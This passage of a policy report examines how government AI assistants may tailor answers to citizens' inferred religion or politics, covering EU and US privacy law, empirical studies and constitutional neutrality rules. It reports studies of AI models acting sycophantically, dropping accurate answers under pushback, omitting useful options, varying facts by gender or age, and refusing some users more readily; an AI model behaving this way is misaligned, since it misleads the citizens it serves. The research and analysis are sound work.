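The EU is now revising these rules. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR, the AI Act and other digital laws to cut costs for business. A leaked draft would have limited Article 9 of the GDPR to data that reveal a sensitive trait directly, which would have undone most of the ruling in C-184/20. The Commission dropped this limit before publishing its proposal.

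It did propose a new exception for sensitive data in the development and operation of AI systems. Operators would have to try to keep such data out and remove any they find. If removal would take disproportionate effort, they would have to stop the data from being used to produce outputs. The exception would help a public body whose model had picked up remarks about religion in its training data, but not one that used a parent's religion to write its answer to her, since that answer is an output.

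The EU member states settled their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that this position keeps the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. The campaign group noyb nevertheless says in *AI* (2026) that it creates "massive loopholes for AI". Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Article 9 applies as it stands until Parliament and the member states agree on a text.

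### The American rule on First Amendment records

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 9, but the Privacy Act of 1974 restricts what federal agencies may record. Under 5 U.S.C. 552a(e)(7), an agency may not maintain a record of how someone exercises her First Amendment rights, which include freedom of religion, speech and assembly. *Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government*, a set of proposals for reforming the Act from the Office of Congresswoman Trahan, notes that Congress passed the Act after Watergate and the exposure of COINTELPRO, a programme of illegal surveillance of people the state considered subversive. In 1975, the White House budget office told agencies to interpret First Amendment activity as broadly as was reasonable. A note in a benefits file that a parent attends Mass every week would almost certainly count as a record of such activity.

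Under the rule's exceptions, an agency may keep such a record if a statute or the person it describes expressly authorises it, or if the record is pertinent to an authorised law enforcement activity and within its scope. The exception for personal authorisation matches the difference between declared and inferred values quite closely. A parent who asks an agency to remember that she wants a religious nursery has expressly authorised the record, but a parent who mentions God while asking about nurseries has not.

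An office that gives childcare advice can't plausibly rely on the law enforcement exception, but other agencies might want its records. Trahan's office accuses immigration authorities of using tools, such as social media scanning, that record protected activity, and of merging the results with data from civilian agencies. People who have heard of this may be careful about what they tell an official chatbot, whatever the government promises about privacy.

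The Privacy Act is less clear than the GDPR about a guess that disappears with the chat. The Act defines "maintain" to include collecting and using information, so deleting the guess quickly does not by itself exempt an agency. However, a "record" must be information about an individual that contains her name or another identifier, so an anonymous chat with no identifier does not count. In *Albright v. United States* (1980), a federal appeals court held that the Act's First Amendment rule applies even to records outside the filing systems that agencies search by name. A saved conversation in which a signed-in parent discusses her faith is therefore probably a record. This will matter more once America.gov connects to Login.gov.

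A model that adjusts its wording without storing a conclusion about the parent probably creates no separate record of her beliefs, but the adjustment can steer her as effectively as a note in her file. Trahan's office argues that the Act was designed for paper files, and wants Congress to regulate the purposes for which agencies use data instead of the systems that hold it. Such a law could cover an assistant that guesses a parent's religion and uses it to order her options, even if it doesn't store the guess.

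## How well do language models infer values, and how do their answers change?

A public body can end up tailoring its answers without ever deciding to, because of the model itself or the software around it.

### How tailoring arises

The simplest cause of a changed answer is the citizen's wording. A language model learns from its training text which words tend to appear together, and people with different outlooks write differently. Someone who thanks God for a daughter is more likely than average to mention church or a large family, so her words make related words more probable in the answer. The model may also calculate something close to a conclusion about her religion. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which researchers gave models social media posts and reviews, and could then read the writer's age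 and gender from the models' internal numbers.

Stored memories are another cause. Products with a memory keep notes on the user and add some of them to the prompt, the text that the model continues. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a system in which a program finds the nine stored notes closest in meaning to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. A note can be close in meaning without being relevant. If Ruth once mentioned that her older son goes to Sunday school, the program might well add that note when she asks about nurseries, whether or not she wanted it to count.

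The operator's instructions can strengthen or weaken the effect of these notes. In the same study, 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, one written with their memories and one without. When the instructions told the model to use memories only if they would meaningfully improve the answer, people preferred the answer with memories in 43.3% of comparisons and the one without in 40.6%. When the instructions encouraged using personal context whenever possible, they preferred the answer with memories in 34.6% and the one without in 49.3%. The researchers chose pairs in which memory made a large difference, so these figures don't describe everyday use, but they give a public body little reason to think citizens want more personalization.

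Training can also reward agreement. Developers have people compare a model's answers, then adjust the model to give more of the kind those people prefer. Since people often like others to agree with them, the model may learn sycophancy. Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025) reports a study by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in which assistants sometimes abandoned accurate answers when users questioned them. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew updates to ChatGPT in 2025 after users noticed it encouraging people who said they had stopped taking their medication. Developers sometimes use software instead of people to judge answers, which could make the problem worse. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, automatic judges chose the answers produced with memories substantially more often than the users did. A government that buys a finished model also gets the effects of this training.

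### How accurate are the guesses?

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, had two models guess from forum posts whether users were Republicans or Democrats. They scored the guesses with F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false labels. Random guessing scores about 0.5 and perfect guessing scores 1. From a single argument on the site Debate.org, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.647, not much better than chance. Combining its most confident guesses about each person raised the score to 0.685 on Debate.org and 0.799 on Reddit, even with posts in the politics category excluded. Guesses based on posts about religion scored almost as high as those based on posts about politics (0.742 against 0.750 on Debate.org), while guesses based on posts about sport, music and fashion scored lower.

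The Reddit figure probably overstates how well GPT-4o would do with the general public, because the people in the sample had written comments that fellow partisans applauded. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well do better.

People also reveal more about their politics in a debating forum than in a question about passports. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used more ordinary conversations. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges asked a chatbot their everyday questions, an average of 90 each. Two models then read each student's conversations and wrote a paragraph guessing the student's political views. Of the students, 71% rated GPT-4.1 Mini's description at least somewhat accurate, and 45% said the same of Claude Sonnet 4's. The models often declined to guess, probably because many students had revealed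 nothing about their politics. A short description can also seem accurate because it is vague, so the students may have rated the descriptions too generously.

Even a fairly accurate system can be wrong about most of the people it labels as holding a rare outlook. Suppose an assistant serves 1,000 people, 100 of whom hold some minority outlook, and it classifies 80% of people correctly in each group. It correctly labels 80 of the 100, but it also labels 180 of the other 900 as holding the outlook. So of the 260 people it labels this way, 180 (69%) don't hold the outlook.

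In general, if a share p of users hold the outlook and the system is right with probability a in each group, the share of its minority labels that are correct is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − a))

With p = 0.1 and a = 0.8, 31% of the labels are correct. Raising the accuracy to 95% brings that share to 68%, so about a third of the labels would still be wrong. Lee and colleagues used samples that were about half Republican and half Democrat. With p = 0.5, the share of correct labels equals the accuracy, so a test of this kind can make a system look far more reliable than it would be at picking out members of a small church. A system that labelled nobody would be correct for 900 of the 1,000 users, compared with 800 for the system in the example.

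An operator could reduce the number of false labels by acting only on confident guesses. GPT-4o scored above 0.8 on the texts where it was most confident and about 0.5 where it was least confident. But more members of the minority would then get the answer meant for everyone else.

### The paired-persona test

None of this matters to citizens unless the answers change. Researchers find out with a paired-persona test, which puts one question to a model as two users who differ only in a chosen trait. For Ruth and Helen, it would go like this:

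1. Fix the relevant facts, such as the child's age, the income and the town.
2. Write two versions of the user that differ only in outlook.
3. Ask the question many times as each user, starting a new conversation every time.
4. Score the answers on something chosen in advance, such as which schemes they mention.
5. Check whether answers to different users differ more than repeated answers to the same user.

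In the notation of the same-answer test, where A(f, v) is the answer to a person with facts f and values v, let d be a measure of how much two answers differ. The effect of the persona is then

average d between A(f, v) and A(f, v′) − average d between two runs of A(f, v)

The subtraction is needed because a model's answers vary even when the user stays the same. *ConsistencyAI* (Banyas, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, adding a description of one of 100 invented Americans to each request. As a control, it asked about one topic, genetically modified food, 100 times as the same person. In 20 of the 25 models, answers to different people were less alike in meaning than repeated answers to one person. In a comparison of only the organisations and other named things in the answers, this held for just 14 models. Most models therefore seem to change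 what they emphasise from user to user more than which things they mention. The comparison is rough because the control covered only one topic.

Results also depend on how the tester conveys the trait. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) finds that different ways of signalling the same persona produce different effects. Following earlier work, *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes writing as the user ("I am a Catholic mother") from telling the model to play the part ("You are a Catholic mother"). Testers should write as the user, because the second version tests how the model plays a role, not how it answers such a user.

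A question with no persona may not be a neutral baseline. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found that models respond to such questions as if a particular kind of person were asking. The researchers gave six models three sets of political questions, varied only the asker's stated identity and collected 30,990 responses. When the researchers asked who the default asker was, the models named an auditor, researcher or academic. When asked which answer that person expected, the models picked the option typical of Democrats 75% of the time. Some of the left-wing lean that other studies have measured in chatbots may therefore be sycophancy towards the people testing them.

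### Shifts in political stance

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) built POLI-SHIFT, a set of tests to measure how far political cues move a model's answers. They tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, and scored each answer on a five-point scale from one side of the issue to the other.

One part of the experiment changed only the politically loaded terms in a question, for example by replacing "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants". All ten models' answers moved towards the side that uses the term, by 0.74 points on average. The seven models that anyone can download switched sides between the two versions in 16.9% of pairs. The three closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, did so in 4.2% of pairs, but they differed widely. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-6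 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%. A public body's choice of model could therefore greatly affect how much its chatbot's answers depend on the user's wording.

Building an assumption into the question had a larger effect, 1.14 points. For example, one version of a question about immigration stressed pressure on public services and the other stressed economic growth. This effect is weaker evidence of tailoring, because the two versions make different claims and a model may just be responding to those claims.

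The researchers also kept the question fixed and added a short biography of the user, drawn from 2,700 combinations of ideology, race, gender, age and education. Stated ideology mattered most by far. The gap between answers to liberals and to conservatives ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B, a Chinese model. The other traits had small and inconsistent effects. So a parent who said she was conservative would probably get noticeably different political answers, but one who only belonged to a group that tends to vote conservative might not. Some models also refused some users more often than others. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable ratings for only 59% of the questions with biographies, and it failed more often when the user was conservative.

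POLI-SHIFT used single questions and stated the ideology outright. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, had ChatGPT infer it. They created one user with typically Republican views on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, one with typically Democratic views, and one who revealed nothing. They conveyed the views through either ChatGPT's memory or its custom instructions, a box in which users tell it about themselves. Repeating the statements up to ten times stored nothing in memory, but after eight messages discussing abortion, ChatGPT saved a paragraph on the user's position and the reasons for it.

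The researchers then asked eight questions on other subjects in new conversations. Answers to the Republican-leaning user used words such as "economy" and "local" more often, while answers to the Democratic-leaning user favored "democracy" and "global". Memory and custom instructions had similar effects. The answers to the user who had revealed nothing most resembled those to the Democratic-leaning user with custom instructions. This is a small study of one older model, GPT-4o, and some of the differences in vocabulary are probably due to chance. But it suggests that a user's views on one subject can affect the answers they get on another, so a remark about faith might affect an answer about childcare.

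The effect seems to be weaker in real conversations. Jain and colleagues showed their students pairs of short explanations of a policy, one written with access to the student's two weeks of conversations and one without, and asked how closely each reflected the student's views. On average, access to the conversations made no significant difference. But when the model had guessed a student's politics correctly, students rated the explanations as significantly closer to their views than when it had declined to guess, by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Better inference could therefore lead to more tailoring even if developers change nothing else.

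### More agreement, fewer options

Stored profiles affect personal advice more strongly. Jain and colleagues also gave five models ten everyday conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and counted how often each model failed to suggest that the user had done anything wrong. With no information about the user, Gemini 2.5 Pro did this 30% of the time. A profile built from the student's conversations raised its rate by 45 percentage points, Claude Sonnet 4's by 33 and GPT-4.1 Mini's by 16. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

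Some of this came from the length of the prompt rather than from tailoring. When the researchers filled the prompt with unrelated conversations that contained nothing about the user, Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable by 15 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 9. A paired-persona test should therefore give both users about the same amount of text, or an effect of length may look like an effect of personality.

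Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, separated the effects of profiles and memories. They tested 13 models with no information about the user, with a profile of ten attributes such as age, health and preferences, with memories of earlier conversations, and with both. They used about 3,000 test cases to measure three risks: bringing in irrelevant personal details, leaving out useful options, and siding with the user. Performance worsened by an average of 45.9%, 41.7% and 61.7% respectively, and profiles generally worsened it more than memories did.

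The result on missing options is the most relevant to a government assistant. The researchers put 100 requests for advice to the models on behalf of 50 invented people. They pooled everything the models suggested, about 20 options for each request, and marked which would be useful to each person. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mentioned 87.4% of the useful options when it had no information about the user, but only 34.2% when it had a profile. The options that it and the other models left out varied with the person's gender, age and physical health. In the childcare example, Ruth would lose options she could have used, and parents of different ages might lose different ones.

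Wang and colleagues measured how much models sided with the user by scoring how well each one stayed neutral. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 55.1 to 0.9 out of 100 when it was given a user profile, and GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 99.5 to 64.6. When the researchers reversed the preference in the profile, so that a user who had favoured A now favoured B, 94.8% of the answers switched sides.

These results come from a stress test. The researchers invented the memories and deliberately made them close in topic to the questions, and the profiles were far more complete than those most services hold. A language model did much of the scoring, although people who checked a sample agreed with it 84% to 90% of the time.

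### Do the facts change too?

Kearney and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's answers to factual questions depend on who seems to be asking. They took 8,011 real conversations between chatbots and 1,396 people whose age, gender, ethnicity and religion they knew. They added a factual question to the end of each conversation, such as whether the user was eligible for a particular American benefit, and supplied all the facts relevant to eligibility. The wording of the question never changed, so any difference in the answers had to come from the earlier conversation.

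The two models tested, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, were both less likely to tell women and non-binary people than men that they were eligible, although the eligibility rules did not depend on gender. The models also gave older people more conservative answers to factual questions about subjects such as climate change, and were less likely to advise them to see a doctor about the same symptoms. For some groups defined by age, religion or region, answers to at least one kind of question differed significantly in at least half of the cases.

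The average shifts were much smaller than this suggests. With thousands of conversations, even tiny differences are statistically significant. The gender effect on benefits was a few hundredths in log odds, which would lower a 50% chance of a "yes" by about one percentage point. That would rarely matter to one applicant, but a national service answers millions of questions, and its errors would fall more often on women. Some users had also said who they were, so the study doesn't show whether the models picked up subtle habits of speech or plain statements. Many of the conversations were about values or controversial subjects, which people don't usually discuss just before asking about a benefit.

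A model sometimes withholds an answer it would give to someone else. *Who's Asking?* (2025) describes a model that correctly answered a question about Parkinson's disease when it had no information about the user, but refused when the user was described as a retiree, apparently treating the question as a request for medical advice. A user described as a skilled safecracker was likely to be refused even on unrelated subjects.

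Official health advice can vary as well. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) asked six models four questions about quitting smoking while posing as twelve different people, and collected 2,880 responses. Every model mentioned approved prescription medicines less often to teenagers than to adults, by 32 to 67 percentage points. Age is medically relevant, so this difference may be justified. Five of the six models also gave fewer facts to people who claimed expertise in healthcare, which is harder to defend. A nurse may need less explanation, but she could still miss a treatment that the model left out.

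Models can give different people different facts, even when all of the facts are true. When Banyas and colleagues asked whether the US–Mexico border was secure, the Chinese model Qwen3-Max began with facts about enforcement for some people, whose average age was 39, and with geography for others, whose average age was 21. Of the 25 models, xAI's Grok-4 gave the most similar facts to different people and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the least similar. America.gov uses models from both families, though not necessarily these versions. Giving everyone similar facts isn't always better. The facts varied most on housing costs, where the answer probably should depend on where a person lives.

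### Why an adviser that cares about feelings tilts its advice

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) offers an economic theory of why this happens. In its model, an AI has better information than the person it advises. The AI's objective is both to be accurate and to have her believe she is well off, which gives it a reason to tilt its advice towards what she would like to believe.

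A simplified version, which is not the paper's own, makes the trade-off clearer. Let θ be the true answer to a question, b the answer the person would like, and m the answer she gets. The adviser picks m to make the following as small as possible:

(m − θ)² + λ(m − b)²

λ is the weight the adviser gives to the parent's feelings. The best choice is m = (θ + λb) / (1 + λ), a weighted average of the truth, θ, and the wish, b. Suppose going back to work would leave Ruth's and Helen's households each €100 a week better off after nursery fees. Ruth wants to stay at home and hopes the figure is zero, while Helen hopes for €200. If λ is 0.25, the adviser tells Ruth €80 and Helen €120.

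In Egorov and Sonin's model, people who understand the adviser's motive can correct for the predictable part of the tilt. If Ruth knew the formula, she could multiply €80 by 1.25 to recover the true figure. But she would still learn less than from an honest adviser, because the answers respond less to the facts. In the simplified version, the answer rises by only €8 when the true figure rises by €10, so correcting for the tilt also magnifies any random error in the answer. People who don't see the motive mistake flattery for information, and their political preferences start to distort their beliefs about facts, which can polarize a population.

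The theory also predicts that well-informed people will get more informative and less slanted advice. This is a problem for a public service, because the people who most need it often know least. The theory further predicts that the distortion matters most when a person's political preferences diverge from what she already believes, and less when they match, contrary to the usual worry about echo chambers. A parent who hopes that staying at home costs little, but suspects that it costs a lot, may be at greater risk than one who is already sure it costs little.

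Training on users' approval can make a language model behave as if it cared about people's feelings, even if it does not. The theory would therefore apply to a government assistant if its operator chose or trained models mainly by citizens' ratings of their answers.

A chatbot can mislead people by selecting facts in a slanted way, even if every statement is true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an unbiased user who updates her beliefs perfectly by the rules of probability. If she suggests a hypothesis and the chatbot picks examples that fit it, she will treat each example as independent evidence and grow more confident without learning anything about whether the hypothesis is true. For example, if Ruth suspects that parents regret using nurseries and asks for their experiences, ten true stories of regret would convince her, even if a thousand other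 parents were delighted.

Results from experiments with people are more mixed. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 336 Americans each discussed defence spending with one of three chatbots. All three gave the same accurate facts, but one framed them to favour lower spending and another to favour higher spending. On average, people's preferences moved in the direction of the framing. However, a third of conservatives who talked to the chatbot favouring cuts, and over half of liberals who talked to the one favouring increases, hardened their original position. Changes in emphasis alone can therefore influence decisions, which is a reason to be cautious about the freedom the same-options test allows.

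*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) finds that a chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning, but notes that such a chatbot may still mention enough points the user had overlooked to improve their choice. Even slanted advice might help someone who would otherwise have consulted nobody.

### From general chatbots to official pages

These results all come from general chatbots or from models that researchers set up for their experiments. None of the experiments was a paired-persona test of a deployed government assistant, and an assistant limited to official pages could behave quite differently.

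The findings on political stance are the least likely to apply to government chatbots, because most questions to a public office aren't political and operators often tell their assistants to decline those that are. The results on profiles and memories don't apply to a service that stores nothing about its users, such as Poland's. They would become relevant if an operator connected its assistant to citizens' records or past conversations, though the results on GPT-5.1 suggest that the effect would still depend heavily on the model.

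The findings on eligibility are harder to dismiss, because Kearney and colleagues gave the models all the relevant facts about the person and still got different answers. They did not supply the official rules, though, and a model given the right page has less room to vary. It would probably be more likely to summarise the right rule in a different order or leave part of it out than to invent a rule for women.

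There is some evidence that general models answer public-service questions unreliably, whoever asks them. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) cites an audit by the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit organisation, which put tens of thousands of such questions to leading models. The answers were inconsistent and sometimes inaccurate, and they repeatedly failed to indicate when a model lacked the relevant information. The inconsistency makes tailoring harder to detect, since two parents asking the same question may get different answers by chance.

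An operator can't tell how its chatbot will behave just from how the underlying model performed elsewhere. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites evidence that the same prompt can get different responses through the API, the direct connection that programmers use, than in the public chatbot, because the chatbot personalizes. A government assistant adds its own instructions, search step and filters to the model, and any of these could remove a difference between Ruth's answer and Helen's or create a new one.

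## What do constitutions require of the state when it informs citizens?

No general rule of constitutional law requires the state to inform its citizens neutrally. Courts have developed narrower duties, each protecting a particular group, such as religious minorities, pupils' parents, political parties or the state's own employees. A message that breaches one of these duties may comply with all the others.

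Suppose the childcare assistant tells every parent about the subsidised nursery and the home-care payment, but mentions the faith-run nursery only to parents it takes to be religious. Ruth hears about the faith-run nursery and Helen doesn't, although Helen might have liked it because it opens early and is close to her office. No court has ruled on an assistant like this, so the cases below apply only by analogy, and some of the analogies are much closer than others.

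| Legal system | What it forbids | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Official preference for one religious denomination | Promoting a policy and leaving out options the government dislikes |
| European Convention on Human Rights | Teaching that aims to indoctrinate pupils against their parents' convictions | Teaching facts that some parents find offensive |
| Germany | Disparaging a religious group, or using public office to help or harm a political party | Factual warnings and factual replies to criticism |
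| Canada | Favouring or hindering a belief, including non-belief | Measures that burden a belief only trivially |
| France | Any show of religious preference by people who carry out a public service | Public money for chaplains in hospitals and prisons |
| United Kingdom | Civil servants unjustifiably favouring particular people or interests | Civil servants explaining and supporting the elected government's policies |

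### The American government may take sides

The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops the government from suppressing other people's speech, but it doesn't require the government to be even-handed in its own. Lawyers call this the government speech doctrine.

The American doctrine of government speech is often traced to *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which the Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, federal rules for clinics that received public money for family planning. Staff had to refer pregnant patients for prenatal care, but could not advise them about abortion or refer them to someone who provided it, even if they asked. The Court held that the government may pay for one approach to a problem without paying for the alternative. In *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009), the Court unanimously allowed a Utah city to refuse a small religious group's monument to its Seven Aphorisms,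 although the park where the group wanted to put it already had a monument to the Ten Commandments. The Court reasoned that permanent monuments in a public park are the government's own speech, even when private donors supply them.

An official chatbot's answers are probably government speech too, since the public body issues them in its own name. If so, an American agency that wanted more mothers in work could publicise nurseries to everyone without mentioning the home-care payment. This would violate most versions of philosophical neutrality, but not the Free Speech Clause.

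*Rust* is the closest American precedent for an official adviser that leaves out an option, and the government won. However, the clinics gave every patient the same restricted advice. The Court also thought the omission would not mislead patients, because the programme offered no care after conception and nobody could expect complete medical advice from it. A doctor could always say that abortion was outside the programme's scope. An assistant that answers "what childcare support exists?" does create an expectation of completeness, and Helen gets no hint that her list is shorter than Ruth's. This is a good reason to distinguish the assistant from the clinics in *Rust*, though the Court did not say that the clinics' rules would otherwise have been unconstitutional.

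American law restricts the government's own speech most clearly on religion. The First Amendment's Establishment Clause bars the government from establishing a religion, and in *Larson v. Valente* (1982) the Supreme Court described the rule against preferring one denomination to another as the clause's "clearest command". Minnesota had required charities to register and report on their fundraising, but exempted religious organisations that got more than half of their contributions from their own members. The exemption covered established churches but not newer groups such as the Unification Church, whose followers sued and won.

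The Court extended this reasoning in *Catholic Charities Bureau v. Wisconsin Labor & Industry Review Commission* (2025). Wisconsin had refused to exempt a Catholic charity from its unemployment tax because the charity served people of every faith and did not try to convert them. The justices ruled unanimously that the state was favoring some denominations over others based on their theology, since some religions require their members to seek converts through charitable work and others forbid it.

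The childcare assistant could make a similar mistake. Suppose it recognises a religious parent by her talk of blessings. Only some denominations encourage such talk, so an equally devout Quaker might never hear about the faith-run nursery. Or the model might pick up Christian phrases more reliably than Muslim ones. If an official had written a rule with this effect, *Larson* would apply almost directly.

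Helen's complaint is weaker because she belongs to no rival denomination. Older decisions also forbid the government to prefer religion to non-religion, but the present Court reads the Establishment Clause more narrowly. The nursery might have a better claim. In *Carson v. Makin* (2022), the Court held that Maine could not pay for children to attend private schools while excluding religious ones. Hiding the nursery from most parents doesn't cut off its funding, but the nursery loses applicants because it is religious. This argument is promising, but it is still only an analogy.

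All these claims are harder to make if nobody chose the pattern. Under *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a government measure does not violate equal protection just because it affects one group more than another. The challenger must show a discriminatory purpose, and in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) the Court added that foreseeing an unequal effect does not amount to such a purpose. A public body could argue that the pattern came from the model's training. The parents could reply that software that sorts people by apparent religion uses a religious classification, whatever its origin. As under data protection law, that argument is easier to make about software that labels each parent than about answers that vary with the parent's wording.

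### Automated messages in other people's names

One recent American case concerned official messages that software sent automatically. During the federal government shutdown in the autumn of 2025, the Department of Education rewrote the out-of-office replies of furloughed employees. The Washington Examiner's *Education Department must remove ‘partisan’ language from employees’ shutdown emails, judge rules* quotes the new text, which blamed "Democrat Senators" for "blocking passage of H.R. 5371", a funding bill. A union, the American Federation of Government Employees, sued in early October. Schultz (2025) reports that the federal judge Christopher Cooper ruled in the union's favour on 7 November. He decided the case without a trial, according to Courthouse News' *Education Department must stop email responses blaming shutdown on 'Democrat Senators'* (2025).

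Cooper ruled against the department because it had made its employees express views they might not share, not because citizens had received partisan automated messages. JURIST's *Judge rules US Education Department violated workers’ rights with partisan shutdown emails* reports his view that political officials are free to blame "whoever they wish", but may not use rank-and-file civil servants as unwilling spokespeople. OPB's *Judge says Education Dept. partisan out-of-office emails violated First Amendment* (2025) quotes him as writing that employees had not agreed to be "a billboard for any given administration's partisan views".

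The remedy followed from that reasoning. According to Work-Bites' *Education Dept. Violated Furloughed Workers’ Free Speech*, the judge barred partisan text from union members' messages, and from everyone else's messages only if the department could not technically separate the two groups. The order did not give members of the public who wrote to the department a right to a neutral reply.

A chatbot has no convictions for the government to override, so if America.gov blamed one party for a delayed passport, the ruling would not help the person waiting. The ruling would be more relevant if an agency sent the model's text over a caseworker's signature. A caseworker whose name appeared under a message praising motherhood to religious parents might object that she never agreed to say it, but the parents could not raise that objection themselves. Cooper did call nonpartisanship the "bedrock" of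 the federal civil service and pointed to the Hatch Act, which restricts federal employees' political activity. That law applies to the people who write a chatbot's instructions. Any wider limit on a partisan federal chatbot would have to come from elsewhere, such as the federal rule on neutral AI.

Britain relies even more on the duties of its officials. The Civil Service Code, which has its legal basis in the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, requires civil servants to act with integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality. They must serve governments of different parties equally well, decide cases on their merits and not ignore inconvenient facts. They must not unjustifiably favour or discriminate against particular individuals or interests.

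The officials behind GOV.UK Chat must follow the Code when they write its instructions. An official who told the chatbot to mention the faith-run nursery only to parents who sound religious would need to justify the difference, and making Helen's answer one line shorter is a poor reason. The Code is much less useful against a slant that no official intended. It gives Helen no claim of her own, because departments enforce it as part of their staff's terms of employment. It also doesn't cover local council staff, who often advise parents about childcare.

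### Objective, critical and pluralistic teaching

European human rights law has a standard for the information itself, which developed in cases about schools. Article 2 of Protocol No. 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights requires states to respect parents' right to an education for their children that fits the parents' religious and philosophical convictions. In *Kjeldsen, Busk Madsen and Pedersen v. Denmark* (1976), Christian parents objected to compulsory sex education in state schools. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against them, reasoning that almost every school subject has some philosophical or religious side and that teaching would become impossible if parents could veto all of it. But the Court also held that the state must convey information in an "objective, critical and pluralistic manner" and may not aim to indoctrinate.

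Norway failed this test in *Folgerø and Others v. Norway* (2007), by nine votes to eight. It had introduced a compulsory subject that combined Christianity with other religions and philosophies, and humanist parents wanted their children excused from all of it. The court accepted that Norwegian schools could spend more time on Christianity because of its place in the country's history. But the subject also treated Christianity differently from other religions and philosophies in kind, and the law gave schools the aim of helping to bring pupils up as Christians. Parents could withdraw children from particular activities, such as prayers, but they had to monitor the lesson plans and in some cases give reasons. The court thought this might make parents feel obliged to reveal intimate details of their beliefs.

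The distinction between quantity and quality carries over well to a government assistant. A list may contain more Lutheran nurseries than Muslim ones if the town has more of them, but describing the Lutheran ones warmly and the Muslim ones with suspicion would be a difference in quality. An assistant that shows the faith-run nursery only to believers also gives Helen a less pluralistic picture than it could. This reasoning is by analogy, because the article covers education and teaching, and a parent who asks about childcare is not a pupil. A court might well demand less of an assistant, since an adult can look elsewhere for information more easily than a child in a classroom. However, a teacher presents the same lesson to the whole class, while a personalized assistant can tell each person something different.

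*Folgerø* also affects how an assistant should find out what a parent wants. A compulsory question about religion, or a demand for reasons, could put her in the same position as the Norwegian parents. In later cases about Greek court oaths and Turkish identity cards, the court confirmed that freedom of religion includes a right not to reveal one's beliefs. An optional question about the kind of nursery she would like avoids this problem. Guessing her preferences arguably doesn't, because she has no chance to decline. This too is an argument by analogy.

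### Canada and France

Canada's rule covers official conduct outside schools. In *Mouvement laïque québécois v. Saguenay (City)* (2015), an atheist, Alain Simoneau, complained that the mayor opened council meetings with a prayer. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the state must neither favour nor hinder any belief, and that non-belief has the same protection. The city had argued that nobody had to take part, and a by-law allowed two minutes after the prayer for people to return. The court did not think this solved the problem, because leaving the room marked people out as non-believers.

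To win, a complainant has to show that the state favoured one belief to the exclusion of others, and that this interfered more than trivially with his own freedom of conscience or religion. Helen could probably meet the first condition if officials had decided to reserve the information for believers. The second is doubtful, because leaving one nursery off her list doesn't obviously interfere with her conscience. A parent might have a better case if her assistant kept addressing her as a believer after she had asked it to stop.

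Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, would protect people earlier than this. They propose a right to refuse official systems that impose "dominant moral assumptions under the guise of neutrality". People could invoke it by showing a credible threat of interference, without proving harm. The proposal draws on early modern Protestant political thought and goes well beyond current American law. It suits systems that make decisions about people better than systems that advise them, because a parent who doesn't want a chatbot's advice can close the chat.

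French law focuses on how the state presents itself. The Constitutional Council, which reviews laws, held in 1986 that the neutrality of public services follows from the principle of equality. Public employees may not display their religion at work, although the people they serve generally may. A law of August 2021 extended the duty of neutrality to private organisations that carry out a public service.

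If Ruth writes that God has blessed her family and a French official replies "God bless you and your daughter", the official breaches the duty of neutrality. The rule was written with human staff in mind, but it would be odd if a chatbot were allowed to send the same words in the office's name. The duty restricts information less than tone, because an office can state that a nursery is Catholic without endorsing Catholicism. But French neutrality also requires offices to treat users equally whatever their beliefs, which is hard to reconcile with telling only some of them that the Catholic nursery exists.

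### German warnings about religious groups

German courts have gone furthest in accepting that official information can itself violate a constitutional right. According to DW, the federal government issued warnings between 1979 and 1984 about the Osho movement, the followers of the Indian spiritual leader Rajneesh Chandra Mohan. It called the movement a "youth religion" and a "psycho-sect", described it as "destructive" and "pseudo-religious", and accused it of manipulating its members.

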